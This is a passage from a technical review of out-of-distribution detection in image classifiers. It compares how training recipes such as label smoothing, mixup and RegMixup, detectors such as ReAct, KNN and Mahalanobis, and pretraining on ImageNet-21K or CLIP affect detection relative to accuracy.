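They chose the exponent q on held-out images and subtracted the mean logit before dividing by the size of the logit vector. In a network trained with label smoothing, mistakes tend to have larger top logits than correct predictions with the same MSP, so the division lowers the mistakes' scores. This recovered most of the lost ability to detect failures. It made little difference to networks trained on ordinary labels, where the top logit doesn't provide this extra information.

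### Refitting the last layer

Since the damage was much greater for scores based on logits than for KNN, Xiong and colleagues tried replacing only the layer that produces the logits. Their method, AugDelete, has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network once, without label smoothing or mixup, and store their feature vectors.
2. Keep every layer except the last one fixed.
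3. Train the last layer again on the stored features with ordinary labels.

On the v2 ResNet-50, this lowered max-logit FPR95 from 84.75% to 63.11%, while accuracy fell only from 80.92% to 80.31%. Using 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and using 20% to 30% gave the full improvement. The method also worked on vision transformers. On torchvision's ViT-B/16, it lowered FPR95 from 86% to 50% and accuracy by 0.14 points.

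On ResNet-50, AUROC recovered fully after refitting, to 83.08% against v1's 83.02%, but FPR95 was still ten points higher than v1's. Most of that gap came from the far OOD sets, where FPR95 was 56% after refitting and 38% for v1.

Refitting the last layer cannot repair the features. KNN's FPR95 stayed at 55.09% because KNN doesn't use that layer. NNGuide is a detector that combines the energy score with similarity to nearby training images. Refitting lowered its FPR95 from 72.07% to 58.22%, still well above the 44.81% it reached on v1.

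The ImageNet-200 networks suggest that much of the damage is in the features. Refitting lowered FPR95 only from 57.8% to 54.7% with label smoothing alone, and from 54.7% to 52.2% with mixup and CutMix. The basic recipe had an FPR95 of 46.9%, so refitting undid less than a third of the increase in both cases.

KNN works almost as well on these features as before, even though they may be damaged. One possible explanation is that KNN, as Sun and colleagues define it, scales every feature vector to length one, so a loss of length would not affect it, whereas logits depend on length directly. Krumpl and colleagues measured such a loss in networks trained with mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe.

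### Keeping mixup but changing the loss

Pinto and colleagues had already proposed a different remedy, which is to keep unblended images in training. Their method, RegMixup, adds the ordinary loss on a clean image to the loss on a blended one:

L = CE(x, y) + CE(x_mix, y_mix)

RegMixup applies the standard cross-entropy loss (CE) to both clean and blended images. Training on clean images makes the network confident about familiar objects, while training on blends makes it unsure about things that resemble no single class. When the team tuned the mixing strength α for accuracy, ordinary mixup worked best at around 0.2 and RegMixup at 10 or 20, which gives nearly even blends.

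They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC on three OOD sets:

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 88.61% | 96.00% | 86.44% |
| Mixup | 97.01% | 83.17% | 87.53% | 84.02% |
| RegMixup | 97.46% | 89.63% | 96.72% | 90.19% |

Pinto and colleagues note that an earlier study found mixup's uncertainty estimates reliable on OOD data, but their own results contradict this. The harm varies across datasets. When they trained the same network on CIFAR-100, mixup lowered AUROC by only one point on SVHN and less than half a point on TinyImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set, the three methods were within two points of one another.

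RegMixup does not fully solve the problem on larger datasets. In Krumpl and colleagues' collection, the RegMixup network had a mean FPR95 of 45.87%, between the original recipe's 42.05% and mixup's 52.89%. On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues found that RegMixup's rate with α = 10 was 48.0%, close to the basic recipe's 46.9%, but with α = 0.2 it rose to 68.7%, worse than ordinary mixup at the same setting. Pinto and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for this result, since adding clean images should have helped.

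Xiong and colleagues' own training method, AugRevise, builds on RegMixup. They had observed that the more evenly a blend mixes two images, the more its largest logit resembles that of an OOD image. Blends can therefore serve as artificial OOD images, provided the network scores them lower than clean ones. AugRevise drops label smoothing, keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, and adds a term to the RegMixup loss that separates clean images from blends. If E is the energy score and m is the larger of λ and 1 − λ, the new term is smallest when

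E(x) − E(x_mix) = −log m

The gap is zero for an unblended image and grows to 0.69 for an even blend. The paper describes the term as fixing the ratio between the largest logits, but the printed formula fixes this energy gap. After training, the method refits the last layer as in AugDelete.

On ImageNet-200, AugRevise raised accuracy from the basic recipe's 86.37% to 87.67% and lowered max-logit FPR95 from 46.90% to 41.72%. Putting label smoothing back raised FPR95 to 43.87% and lowered accuracy slightly.

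The next table compares the repairs on the full ImageNet, all with a ResNet-50 and the max-logit score.

| Network | Accuracy | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 76.18% | 67.84% | 38.20% | 53.02% |
| v2 | 80.92% | 86.00% | 83.49% | 84.75% |
| v2, last layer refitted | 80.31% | 70.05% | 56.18% | 63.11% |
| v2, all layers fine-tuned on ordinary labels | 80.08% | 70.74% | 45.45% | 58.10% |
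| v2, fine-tuned with AugRevise for 10 epochs | 79.86% | 66.17% | 41.85% | 54.01% |
| AugRevise from scratch, 100 epochs | 77.70% | 62.37% | 35.74% | 49.06% |

Fine-tuning all layers instead of just the last lowered this ResNet-50's FPR95 on the far sets by another 11 points, although Xiong and colleagues describe the benefit as marginal or absent. For the Swin-T transformer, fine-tuning all layers made detection worse than refitting the last layer alone. Ten epochs of AugRevise brought v2's FPR95 within a point of v1's and kept most of v2's extra accuracy.

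The effect of mixup can also depend on the detector. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that mixup lowered AUROC by 3.61% for MSP and 15.34% for the energy score, but raised it by 6.38% for the paper's own detector, which represents outputs as points on a sphere.

Results on ImageNet-200 show most clearly that high accuracy doesn't have to come with worse detection. Xiong and colleagues trained two networks there for 200 epochs each, one with the original v2 recipe and one with the AugRevise changes added. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 88.08% and 88.14%, but the changes lowered the FPR95 from 69.4% to 41.8%.

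## Why the ranking of models depends on the detector

The same training recipe can rank best with one detector and worst with another. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200 with seven recipes and tested each with two detectors, MSP and ASH. ASH removes the smaller entries of the feature vector, rescales the rest and then computes the energy score. The table gives AUROC on the near-OOD sets.

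| Recipe | Accuracy | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMixup | 87.25% | 84.13% | 79.38% |
| AugMix | 87.01% | 83.49% | 82.87% |
| RandAugment | 86.58% | 83.17% | 81.56% |
| Ordinary training | 86.37% | 83.34% | 82.38% |
| PixMix | 85.79% | 82.15% | 81.36% |
| DeepAugment | 85.00% | 81.39% | 80.61% |
| StyleAugment | 83.41% | 80.99% | 80.65% |

With MSP, the recipes rank almost exactly in order of accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.96), but with ASH the correlation is 0.18. RegMixup causes nearly all of the difference because it ranks first with MSP and last with ASH, and the same is true on the far-OOD sets. Someone who studied these seven recipes with MSP alone would conclude that accuracy is an excellent guide to detection.

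### Splitting up the variation

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much such mismatches matter across their 56 ResNet-50s and 21 detectors. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of numbers among its possible sources.

Suppose model A has an AUROC of 90% with one detector and 80% with another, and model B has 86% and 76%. B is four points worse with either detector, and the second detector is ten points worse on either model, so a model effect plus a detector effect accounts for all four numbers. If B instead had 76% with the first detector and 86% with the second, its average would still be 81%, but it would beat A with the second detector. Adding a model effect and a detector effect could no longer reproduce all four numbers. Statisticians call the difference that remains an interaction.

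The AUROCs also varied with the category of OOD images. The full breakdown is:

| Source of variation | Share of AUROC variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Model–detector interaction | 21.05% |
| Model alone | 9.69% |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Detector–category interaction | 5.30% |
| Model–category interaction | 3.39% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The largest share of the variation arises because some OOD images are harder for nearly every combination of model and detector. This doesn't help in choosing a model, since every candidate will face the same images. Of the remaining variation, the interaction between model and detector accounts for more than twice as much as the model alone. These shares imply that the AUROCs two different detectors give the 56 networks have an average correlation of only about 0.3.

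An interaction with many combinations can look large because it picks up noise. The statistical tests in Krumpl and colleagues' supplement account for this. The variation from the model–detector interaction is about eight times what the unexplained variation alone would produce, so most of it is real. For the interaction of all three factors, the ratio is only 1.16, so most of that 8.66% could be noise.

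Krumpl and colleagues also repeated the analysis four times, leaving out one OOD category each time. Without the near-OOD sets, the model–detector interaction's share of the variation rose to about a third. They explain that all detectors struggle on near-OOD images, which hides differences between model–detector pairs. But the model's own share also rose, from 9.69% to 16.66%, so the interaction's share was still about twice as large. Much of the rise probably comes from removing the gap between hard and easy images, which leaves less variation to divide up. In all four repeats, the interaction effect was between 1.7 and 2.4 times as large as the model effect.

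These percentages depend on which training recipes and detectors were included. A study with only ordinary recipes, or without the weakest detectors, would probably find a smaller interaction.

### How ReAct works, and where it stops working

ReAct detects OOD images very well on a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe and very badly on one trained with the newest recipe. It is based on the observation that, in an ordinary network, ID images produce fairly steady feature activations, while those from OOD images are lower on average but more erratic, with occasional large spikes. A few spikes can give an OOD image a large logit.

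ReAct removes the spikes in three steps:

1. It sets a ceiling c at a chosen percentile of the activations that ID images produce, such as the 90th.
2. It lowers every entry of the new image's feature vector that exceeds the ceiling, replacing fᵢ with min(fᵢ, c).
3. It passes the clipped vector through the last layer and computes the energy score from the resulting logits.

In an invented example, a model has four features and a single class whose logit is their sum. An ID image has activations of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and an OOD image has 0.2, 0.1, 4.5 and 0.3. The logits are 4.2 and 5.1, so a detector that uses the logit as its score rates the OOD image as more likely to be in-distribution. Capping each activation at 1.5 leaves the ID image's logit at 4.2 and lowers the OOD image's to 2.1.

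Clipping can make detection worse in a network with a different activation pattern. Suppose the ID image has activations of 0.1, 0, 3.5 and 0.2, because the network recognises the object with one strong feature, and the OOD image has 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The activations sum to logits of 3.8 for the ID image and 2.4 for the OOD image, so the ID image correctly scores higher. Clipping at 1.5 lowers the ID logit to 1.8 and leaves the OOD logit at 2.4, which reverses the order.

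Krumpl and colleagues ran ReAct on the four networks whose max-logit scores they had plotted, again with iNaturalist as the OOD set. They also measured the features each network produced for ImageNet test images. The last three columns are relative to the original recipe.

| Training | Max-logit FPR95 | ReAct FPR95 | Feature variance | Mean feature length | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
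| Original recipe | 30.62% | 16.75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixup | 57.70% | 40.46% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 2.04 |

Feature variance is the total spread of the feature vectors around their mean. "Effective dimensions" is the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions that spread covers. The team also counted activations below 0.001. Compared with the original recipe, these were about as common with mixup, several times as common with CutMix and more than 100 times as common with TorchVision 2.

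Krumpl and colleagues conclude that the newer recipes progressively compress the features and so destroy the pattern ReAct relies on. Their plots of each feature's average activation show the pattern changing from one recipe to the next, but the table supports only part of the conclusion. Mixup and CutMix make ReAct much worse, but they also make the max-logit score worse, and ReAct still leads it by 17 and 12 points respectively, compared with 14 on the original recipe. So ReAct's clipping seems to help about as much on those two networks as on the original, and the underlying logits have deteriorated.

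ReAct falls behind only on TorchVision 2, by 11 points. Clipping may not be the main cause of that gap. ReAct computes an energy score after clipping, and Xiong and colleagues found the energy score almost useless on the v2 weights and worse than the max-logit score.

The word "compress" is only partly accurate, because the feature vectors got shorter but spread over about twice as many effective dimensions on TorchVision 2 as on the original recipe. Shrinking every vector to 0.34 of its length would cut the variance to about 0.12 of its original value, but the measured figure is 0.24, so the features are more spread out relative to their length. Shorter vectors alone shouldn't disable ReAct, because its ceiling is a percentile and shrinks along with them. The change in the pattern of activations, including the many near-zero ones, is a more likely reason that ReAct fails.

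### Detectors that assume less

KNN makes no assumption about spikes, which fits with its nearly unchanged results between the v1 and v2 weights.

GRAM and fDBD also held up well across the 56 networks. On average, GRAM's AUROC was 1.74 points lower on the other networks than on the original recipe, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower. fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries where the predicted class would change. Krumpl and colleagues argue that both detectors depend less than ReAct on the absolute size of activations.

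When the 21 detectors were ranked by mean AUROC on each network and their ranks were averaged over all the networks, SCALE came first with a mean rank of 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). SCALE resembles ASH but removes no features. It multiplies them by a factor that depends on how much of the total activation comes from the largest entries. GRAM's mean rank was 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The two intervals overlap, so SCALE's lead is not secure. SCALE's interval is about 50% wider than GRAM's because its rank varied more between networks.

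A detector can have a good average rank across networks and still fail badly on one of them. Suppose detector X has an AUROC of 95% on three networks and 60% on a fourth, while detector Y has 90% on all four. X has the better mean rank, 1.25 against 1.75, but the worse mean AUROC, 86% against 90%. Y is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which network they'll run, but its stability doesn't matter to someone who has already tested X on the only network they'll use.

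A detector whose performance varies little between models is not necessarily a good one. KLM, which compares a network's output probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, performs no worse on networks that are more accurate than those trained with the original recipe, but it is among the lower-ranked detectors.

Krumpl and colleagues call detectors such as ReAct and SCALE "specialists". ReAct, SCALE and ASH all get their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, as do some weaker detectors such as DICE and GradNorm. This is probably because researchers developed and tested them on that network. A detector that exploits properties specific to one network will look excellent in a benchmark that uses that network.

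Networks often differed most on the extreme and synthetic images, which should be easy to detect. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layers may discard the simple visual information that distinguishes a handwritten digit from a photograph. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, was notably robust on these images.

However, GRAM's good results depend on the implementation. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a different implementation had an AUROC of 61.70% on the near-OOD sets and 79.71% on the far-OOD sets with the v1 ResNet-50, well below MSP on both. Krumpl and colleagues used a version that follows the original method more closely. A detector that is stable across recipes can still vary across architectures, as GRAM did in the label-noise study.

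### Larger and more varied collections

In their survey of 525 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues replaced MSP with several other scores and built new OOD tests for each combination of model and score. One of these scores, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant before softmax and slightly changes the image to raise the model's top probability. ODIN improved detection for most models, in some cases greatly, but worsened it for others. For some models, the effect also depended on how hard the OOD images were. For the large vision transformer ViT-L/32-384, ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% on the easiest images and 9% on the hardest.

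The max-logit score, by contrast, detected out-of-distribution inputs less well than MSP on most models, but it raised the AUROC of ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%. On the v1 ResNet-50, however, the max-logit score beats MSP. The difference may be because many models in the survey were trained with newer recipes that include label smoothing or mixup. MSP also does better on the v2 weights, which came from such a recipe. Galil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

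The similar rankings found at neighbouring difficulty levels hold only if the score stays the same. But ViT-L/32-384 was the best model with every score tested, which is a counterexample to the idea that no model is better than another in general. However, these scores are all computed from the same logits, which leaves less room for their rankings to differ than with, say, MSP and KNN.

Switching between detectors that draw on different parts of the network can completely reverse the ranking of models. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers, using a different measure from FPR95. They set the threshold to accept 99% of the training images a model classifies correctly, then count two kinds of error on the test images: rejecting an image the model classifies correctly, and accepting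 one it gets wrong. Accepting an OOD image always counts as the second kind. The figures below are error rates averaged over four OOD sets and four sets of images of known classes, so lower is better.

| Model | MSP | KNN | ViM | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 31.83% | 72.95% | 68.34% | 52.56% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.59% | 69.22% | 46.66% | 48.40% |
| SENet154 | 28.71% | 24.79% | 23.81% | 68.06% |
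| Swin-B | 25.85% | 29.94% | 25.71% | 59.88% |

SENet154, a large convolutional network, is the best of these four models with ViM and the worst with GradNorm, a detector based on the gradients of the network's loss. With GradNorm, it wrongly accepted more than 97% of the images in every OOD set.

MSP looks far steadier here than it does in Krumpl and colleagues' rankings. The measure favours MSP because it rewards detectors for rejecting misclassified images, and MSP gives those images low scores. KNN's result on the ResNet-50 is harder to explain. Even with a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified training images, KNN accepted 96% of the iNaturalist images, whereas Xiong and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of about 52% for KNN on the v1 weights. A difference in implementation seems more likely to explain this gap than a difference in measure.

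Zhu and colleagues also compared training recipes for the ResNet-50. MSP and KNN worked best on a network trained with knowledge distillation. GradNorm did better than ViM on a network trained with added noise but worse on one trained with automatically chosen distortions. Distillation always helped MSP, but its effect on KNN varied by network. It lowered KNN's error by 26.95% on the ResNet-50 and raised it by 8.96% on DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

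Zhang and colleagues found that no detector was best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, KNN had the highest near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc detectors (90.64%), while ASH was among the weaker ones (75.27%). On ImageNet, ASH was the best at 78.17%, and KNN scored 71.10%, five points below MSP. The networks differed as well as the datasets, so either could explain the change in ranking. Krumpl and colleagues cite the same benchmark for the suggestion that researchers have unintentionally tuned many detectors to convolutional networks. In their own small test on four vision transformers, detectors that reshape activations got much worse, while KNN and GRAM held up better, which is consistent with that suggestion.

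### Picking the best detector for each model

An operator could try every detector on each model and keep the best one. But comparing detectors requires OOD images, and nobody has a sample that covers everything a deployed system will receive.

Benchmarks use a validation set to choose each detector's settings. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for this purpose and used the rest of that collection as one of the three far-OOD test sets, so the validation images resemble part of the test data. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned their detectors with held-out OOD images. Even with this tuning, the interaction between model and detector remained large.

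The choice can go wrong when the validation images are of a different kind from those that arrive later. These are Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs for the v1 ResNet-50:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |

An operator who compared MSP and ViM on far-OOD images would pick ViM and expect a gain of about seven points. If the system then received near-OOD images, ViM would score four points lower than MSP. On this network, ASH beats both detectors on both groups of images, so an operator who included it could simply choose ASH. But ASH is one of the specialists, and on another network the operator may have to choose between detectors whose order changes between near-OOD and far-OOD images.

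Tuning a detector's settings to each model also requires OOD images of the right difficulty. Galil and colleagues chose their ODIN settings using only seven models and applied them to all the others, though they expect that tuning for each model and difficulty level would give better results.

Models can still differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs when each is paired with its best detector. Xiong and colleagues' results for the v1 and v2 weights include five detectors: MSP, max-logit, energy, KNN and NNGuide. With max-logit, v2's FPR95 is 32 points higher than v1's. With the best of the five for each network, the gap shrinks to about ten points, with v1 at 44.81% using NNGuide and v2 at 55.09% using KNN. The less accurate network, v1, still detects out-of-distribution inputs better.

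## Pretraining data, vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many developers instead start with a network already trained on a larger collection of images (pretraining) and train it further on their own classes (fine-tuning). Pretraining usually raises accuracy and also exposes the network to objects outside its final classes. This could make accuracy a better guide to detection, because pretraining improves both, or a worse one, because equally accurate networks may have seen very different images.

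### Where the straight line breaks up

Li and colleagues measured the AUROC of MSP for 54 ImageNet classifiers from nine architecture families, including VGG, MobileNet, ResNet, ConvNeXt and ViT. Some had trained only on ImageNet, while others had first trained on ImageNet-21K, its subset ImageNet-12K, a billion Instagram pictures or captioned web images.

Among the weaker classifiers, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, results on ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues' closely matched test set, became much more scattered, and pretraining data mattered more. Li and colleagues report this scatter for ImageNet-OOD but not for Textures, their other test set. The difference is probably because ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K pictures, and the best ViT and ConvNeXt networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Their AUROC jumped while their accuracy barely changed.

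A small experiment in the same paper suggests why pretraining could help detection in a way that accuracy does not measure. A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which were not in its training data, almost entirely overlapped its features for cats, and a feature-based detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The three-class task did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. A network pretrained on many kinds of animal would probably have features that distinguish the two.

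Scale alone improves OOD detection slowly. To set an upper benchmark, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, though a real detector would not have both available for training. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, a transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features. With MSP, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the DINOv2 network.

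### The same architecture with and without ImageNet-21K

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining because it tests two versions of several architectures. The paper evaluates eleven detectors on NINCO, which contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, and averages FPR95 over the classes. "Best" is the lowest rate that any of the eleven detectors reached on a given network.

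| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP FPR95 | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| Swin V2-B | none | 84.6% | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Swin V2-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 51.1% | 37.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 84.4% | 64.7% | 58.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 47.2% | 40.5% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | none | 85.1% | 65.3% | 54.4% |
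| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet-21K | 85.6% | 50.7% | 45.4% |

In the clearest case, EfficientNetV2-M, pretraining raised accuracy by half a point and lowered MSP's false-positive rate by almost 15 points. Among the 12 networks without pretraining, each extra point of accuracy is associated with a drop of about 1.1 points in MSP's false-positive rate, so the accuracy gain accounts for very little of the improvement.

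Bitterwolf and colleagues report that MSP's FPR95 falls roughly linearly as accuracy rises, but that this relation disappears when each network uses its best detector. That slightly overstates the change. Calculated from their figures for the 12 networks without pretraining, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and FPR95 is −0.80 with MSP and −0.56 with the best detector, though with so few networks the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

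Pretraining mattered far more than accuracy for the best detectors. BiT-m, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had an accuracy of 82.3% and a best FPR95 of 40.7%. None of the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 below 53.7%, though eight of them were more accurate than BiT-m.

### Different pretraining at the same accuracy

Larger pretraining sets did not always improve detection more than smaller ones. The next table lists seven of the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, all with accuracies between 86% and 87%. CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains a network to match pictures with their captions. JFT-300M contains roughly 300 million images.

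| Pretraining | Network | Accuracy | MSP | Max-logit | Mahalanobis | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B | 86.0% | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | Swin V2-B | 86.3% | 51.1% | 41.1% | 62.8% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | ConvNeXt-B | 86.3% | 47.2% | 41.1% | 49.6% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | DeiT III-B | 86.7% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 53.9% | 47.7% |
| CLIP | ViT-B | 86.2% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
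| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | ViT-B | 87.0% | 48.8% | 43.7% | 57.7% | 39.1% |
| JFT-300M | EfficientNet-B7 | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 55.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's feature vector f lies from the nearest class average μ_c:

S(x) = −min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the training features vary around their class averages. Its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where training images vary a lot. The score therefore depends on the shape of the whole feature space, which accuracy hardly constrains. Among models within one point of each other in accuracy, the score's FPR95 ranges from 27.5% to 87.4%.

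Different kinds of pretraining also suit different detectors. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K works best with Mahalanobis, the Swin transformer with ReAct, and the CLIP network with the extra ImageNet-12K stage with a score based on cosine similarity. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that cosine scores fit CLIP because its training compares pictures and captions by cosine similarity. EfficientNet-B7's best FPR95 is slightly better without JFT-300M pretraining (53.7%) than with it (55.7%), even though the version without it is 1.9 points less accurate.

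### Transformers that saw only ImageNet

Vision transformers have a reputation as good detectors, partly because some ranked highest in Galil and colleagues' survey. Much of their success may come from pretraining. Without pretraining, the ViT-B in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison had a best FPR95 of 57.1%, much like ConvNeXt-B's 58.6%.

Krumpl and colleagues tested this with four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. One came from AugReg, a study of augmentation and regularisation, and another from DeiT, a recipe for training transformers on less data. The third was trained with SAM, a method for finding weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The fourth used MAE, which first trains the network to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The transformers had higher accuracy than the ResNet-50s, but their AUROC, averaged over the same 21 detectors and eight OOD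 sets, was no better. Four networks of one size are too few for a correlation, but they fit the other comparison, where changing the architecture without changing the data made a modest difference.

Some of their ResNet-50s show how learning without labels affects the two measurements. MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, appears at three training lengths:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
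| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.99% | 50.33% |
| MoCo v3, 300 epochs | 72.84% | 50.55% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.62% | 49.76% |
| SimCLRv2 | 74.96% | 41.76% |
| SupCon | 77.37% | 63.43% |

Training MoCo v3 ten times as long raised accuracy by 5.6 points but did not change detection. SupCon and SimCLRv2 both learn by comparing images, but SupCon also uses class labels to pull images of the same class together. SupCon is more accurate but accepts far more OOD images as in-distribution. One plausible reason is that pulling a class together discards differences that classification doesn't need but that could have distinguished unknown objects. This is only a guess, because the two networks also differ in other ways.

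### 296 fine-tuned transformers

A network's behaviour also depends on how developers fine-tune it. In *How to train your ViT for OOD detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) collected 296 ViT-B networks that classify the usual 1,000 classes. For 222 of them, training began on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K, with varying augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and continued on ImageNet at one of two learning rates. The rest started from CLIP. Müller and Hein tested the networks on NINCO and on the "unit tests" from Bitterwolf and colleagues, which are 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as all-black or all-grey pictures, that any good detector should reject.

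With the max-logit score, FPR95 on NINCO followed accuracy fairly well, whatever the pretraining data. For networks trained only on ImageNet, Müller and Hein report a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and detection on NINCO. With the Mahalanobis score, the CLIP networks did much worse than others of similar accuracy, often with an FPR95 above 90%. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached the lowest rates in the study, below 30%.

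The published results for the 54 ViT-B/16 networks from ImageNet-21K allow a closer look. These are Pearson correlations between accuracy and FPR95, calculated from those results:

| Detector and test | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Max-logit, NINCO | −0.85 |
| Mahalanobis, NINCO | −0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, unit tests | −0.06 |

Four networks that were pretrained without augmentation or dropout are much less accurate than the rest, and they strengthen the first two correlations. Without them, the correlations are still −0.76 and −0.73. So among networks with the same architecture, pretraining set and basic recipe, accuracy is a good guide to detection on natural images, even when accuracies span only a few points, but it is no guide to detection on artificial images.

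The clearest evidence comes from pairs that share a pretrained checkpoint and differ only in the learning rate of fine-tuning:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Accuracy | Max-logit, NINCO | Mahalanobis, NINCO | Mahalanobis, unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 83.3% | 49.9% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| A | 0.03 | 83.3% | 47.1% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| B | 0.01 | 83.7% | 46.2% | 32.9% | 24.6% |
| B | 0.03 | 83.7% | 44.4% | 34.1% | 69.9% |

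The accuracies in each pair are identical to one decimal place, and the results on NINCO are close. But the higher learning rate made the Mahalanobis detector accept 27 to 45 percentage points more of the simplest images in the test. The max-logit score rejected nearly all of them in every row.

High accuracy did not guarantee good detection. Thirteen of the 54 networks reached at least 84% accuracy. With Mahalanobis, five of them accepted almost none of the unit-test images as in-distribution, while the other eight accepted more than a third. All five had the larger weight decay in pretraining and the lower learning rate in fine-tuning, and all eight had the smaller weight decay. Müller and Hein hypothesize that strong weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure, which fine-tuning at a low learning rate then preserves. Among networks with the larger weight decay and lower learning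 rate, higher ImageNet-21K accuracy before fine-tuning also went with lower FPR95 on NINCO (correlation −0.72).

Among the networks that started from CLIP, accuracy and FPR95 did not correlate well, and networks with quite different accuracies often detected OOD images about equally well. The networks' fine-tuning recipes differed in mixup and label smoothing, which may have weakened the correlation, but Müller and Hein did not isolate that effect.

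### CLIP features without fine-tuning

The strongest correlation in this literature comes from pretrained networks without fine-tuning. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 25 such networks using only their feature vectors, with no trained last layer. They used four pairs of datasets: ImageNet against ImageNet-O, ImageNet against NINCO, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against each other in both directions.

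They measured the two abilities in similar ways:

1. For classification, they found the 20 training images with the most similar features and predicted the label from those neighbours.
2. For detection, they scored each image by its cosine similarity to the single closest training image. This ranks images exactly as the KNN score does with k = 1.

For the CLIP networks, a linear fit between accuracy and AUROC had an R² of at least 0.92 on all four pairs (a correlation of at least 0.96). This relationship holds across transformers and convolutional networks, so the CLIP networks are an exception to the weak correlations elsewhere.

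Several features of the set-up favour a strong link between accuracy and detection. Both measurements depend on the same distances. If the nearest training images show the same kind of object, the vote gives the right label, and a familiar image also gets a high similarity. A softmax classifier doesn't tie accuracy to detection in this way. CLIP also learns from captions, so its training has no class labels for label smoothing or mixup to soften, as they do in the torchvision recipe. The models also varied widely in size and training data. The CLIP transformers alone ranged from 86 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the training sets from 400 million to 2 billion captioned images.

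The line was fitted only to CLIP networks, which share a training objective and differ largely in scale. On the CIFAR tests, R² was 0.95 for CLIP networks and 0.82 for supervised and self-supervised networks pretrained on ImageNet. When Adaloglou and colleagues compared only ViT-B networks with different pretraining, the ranking on one CIFAR test did not always match the ranking on the other. The result therefore supports choosing a larger CLIP network over a smaller one, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between two networks of the same size.

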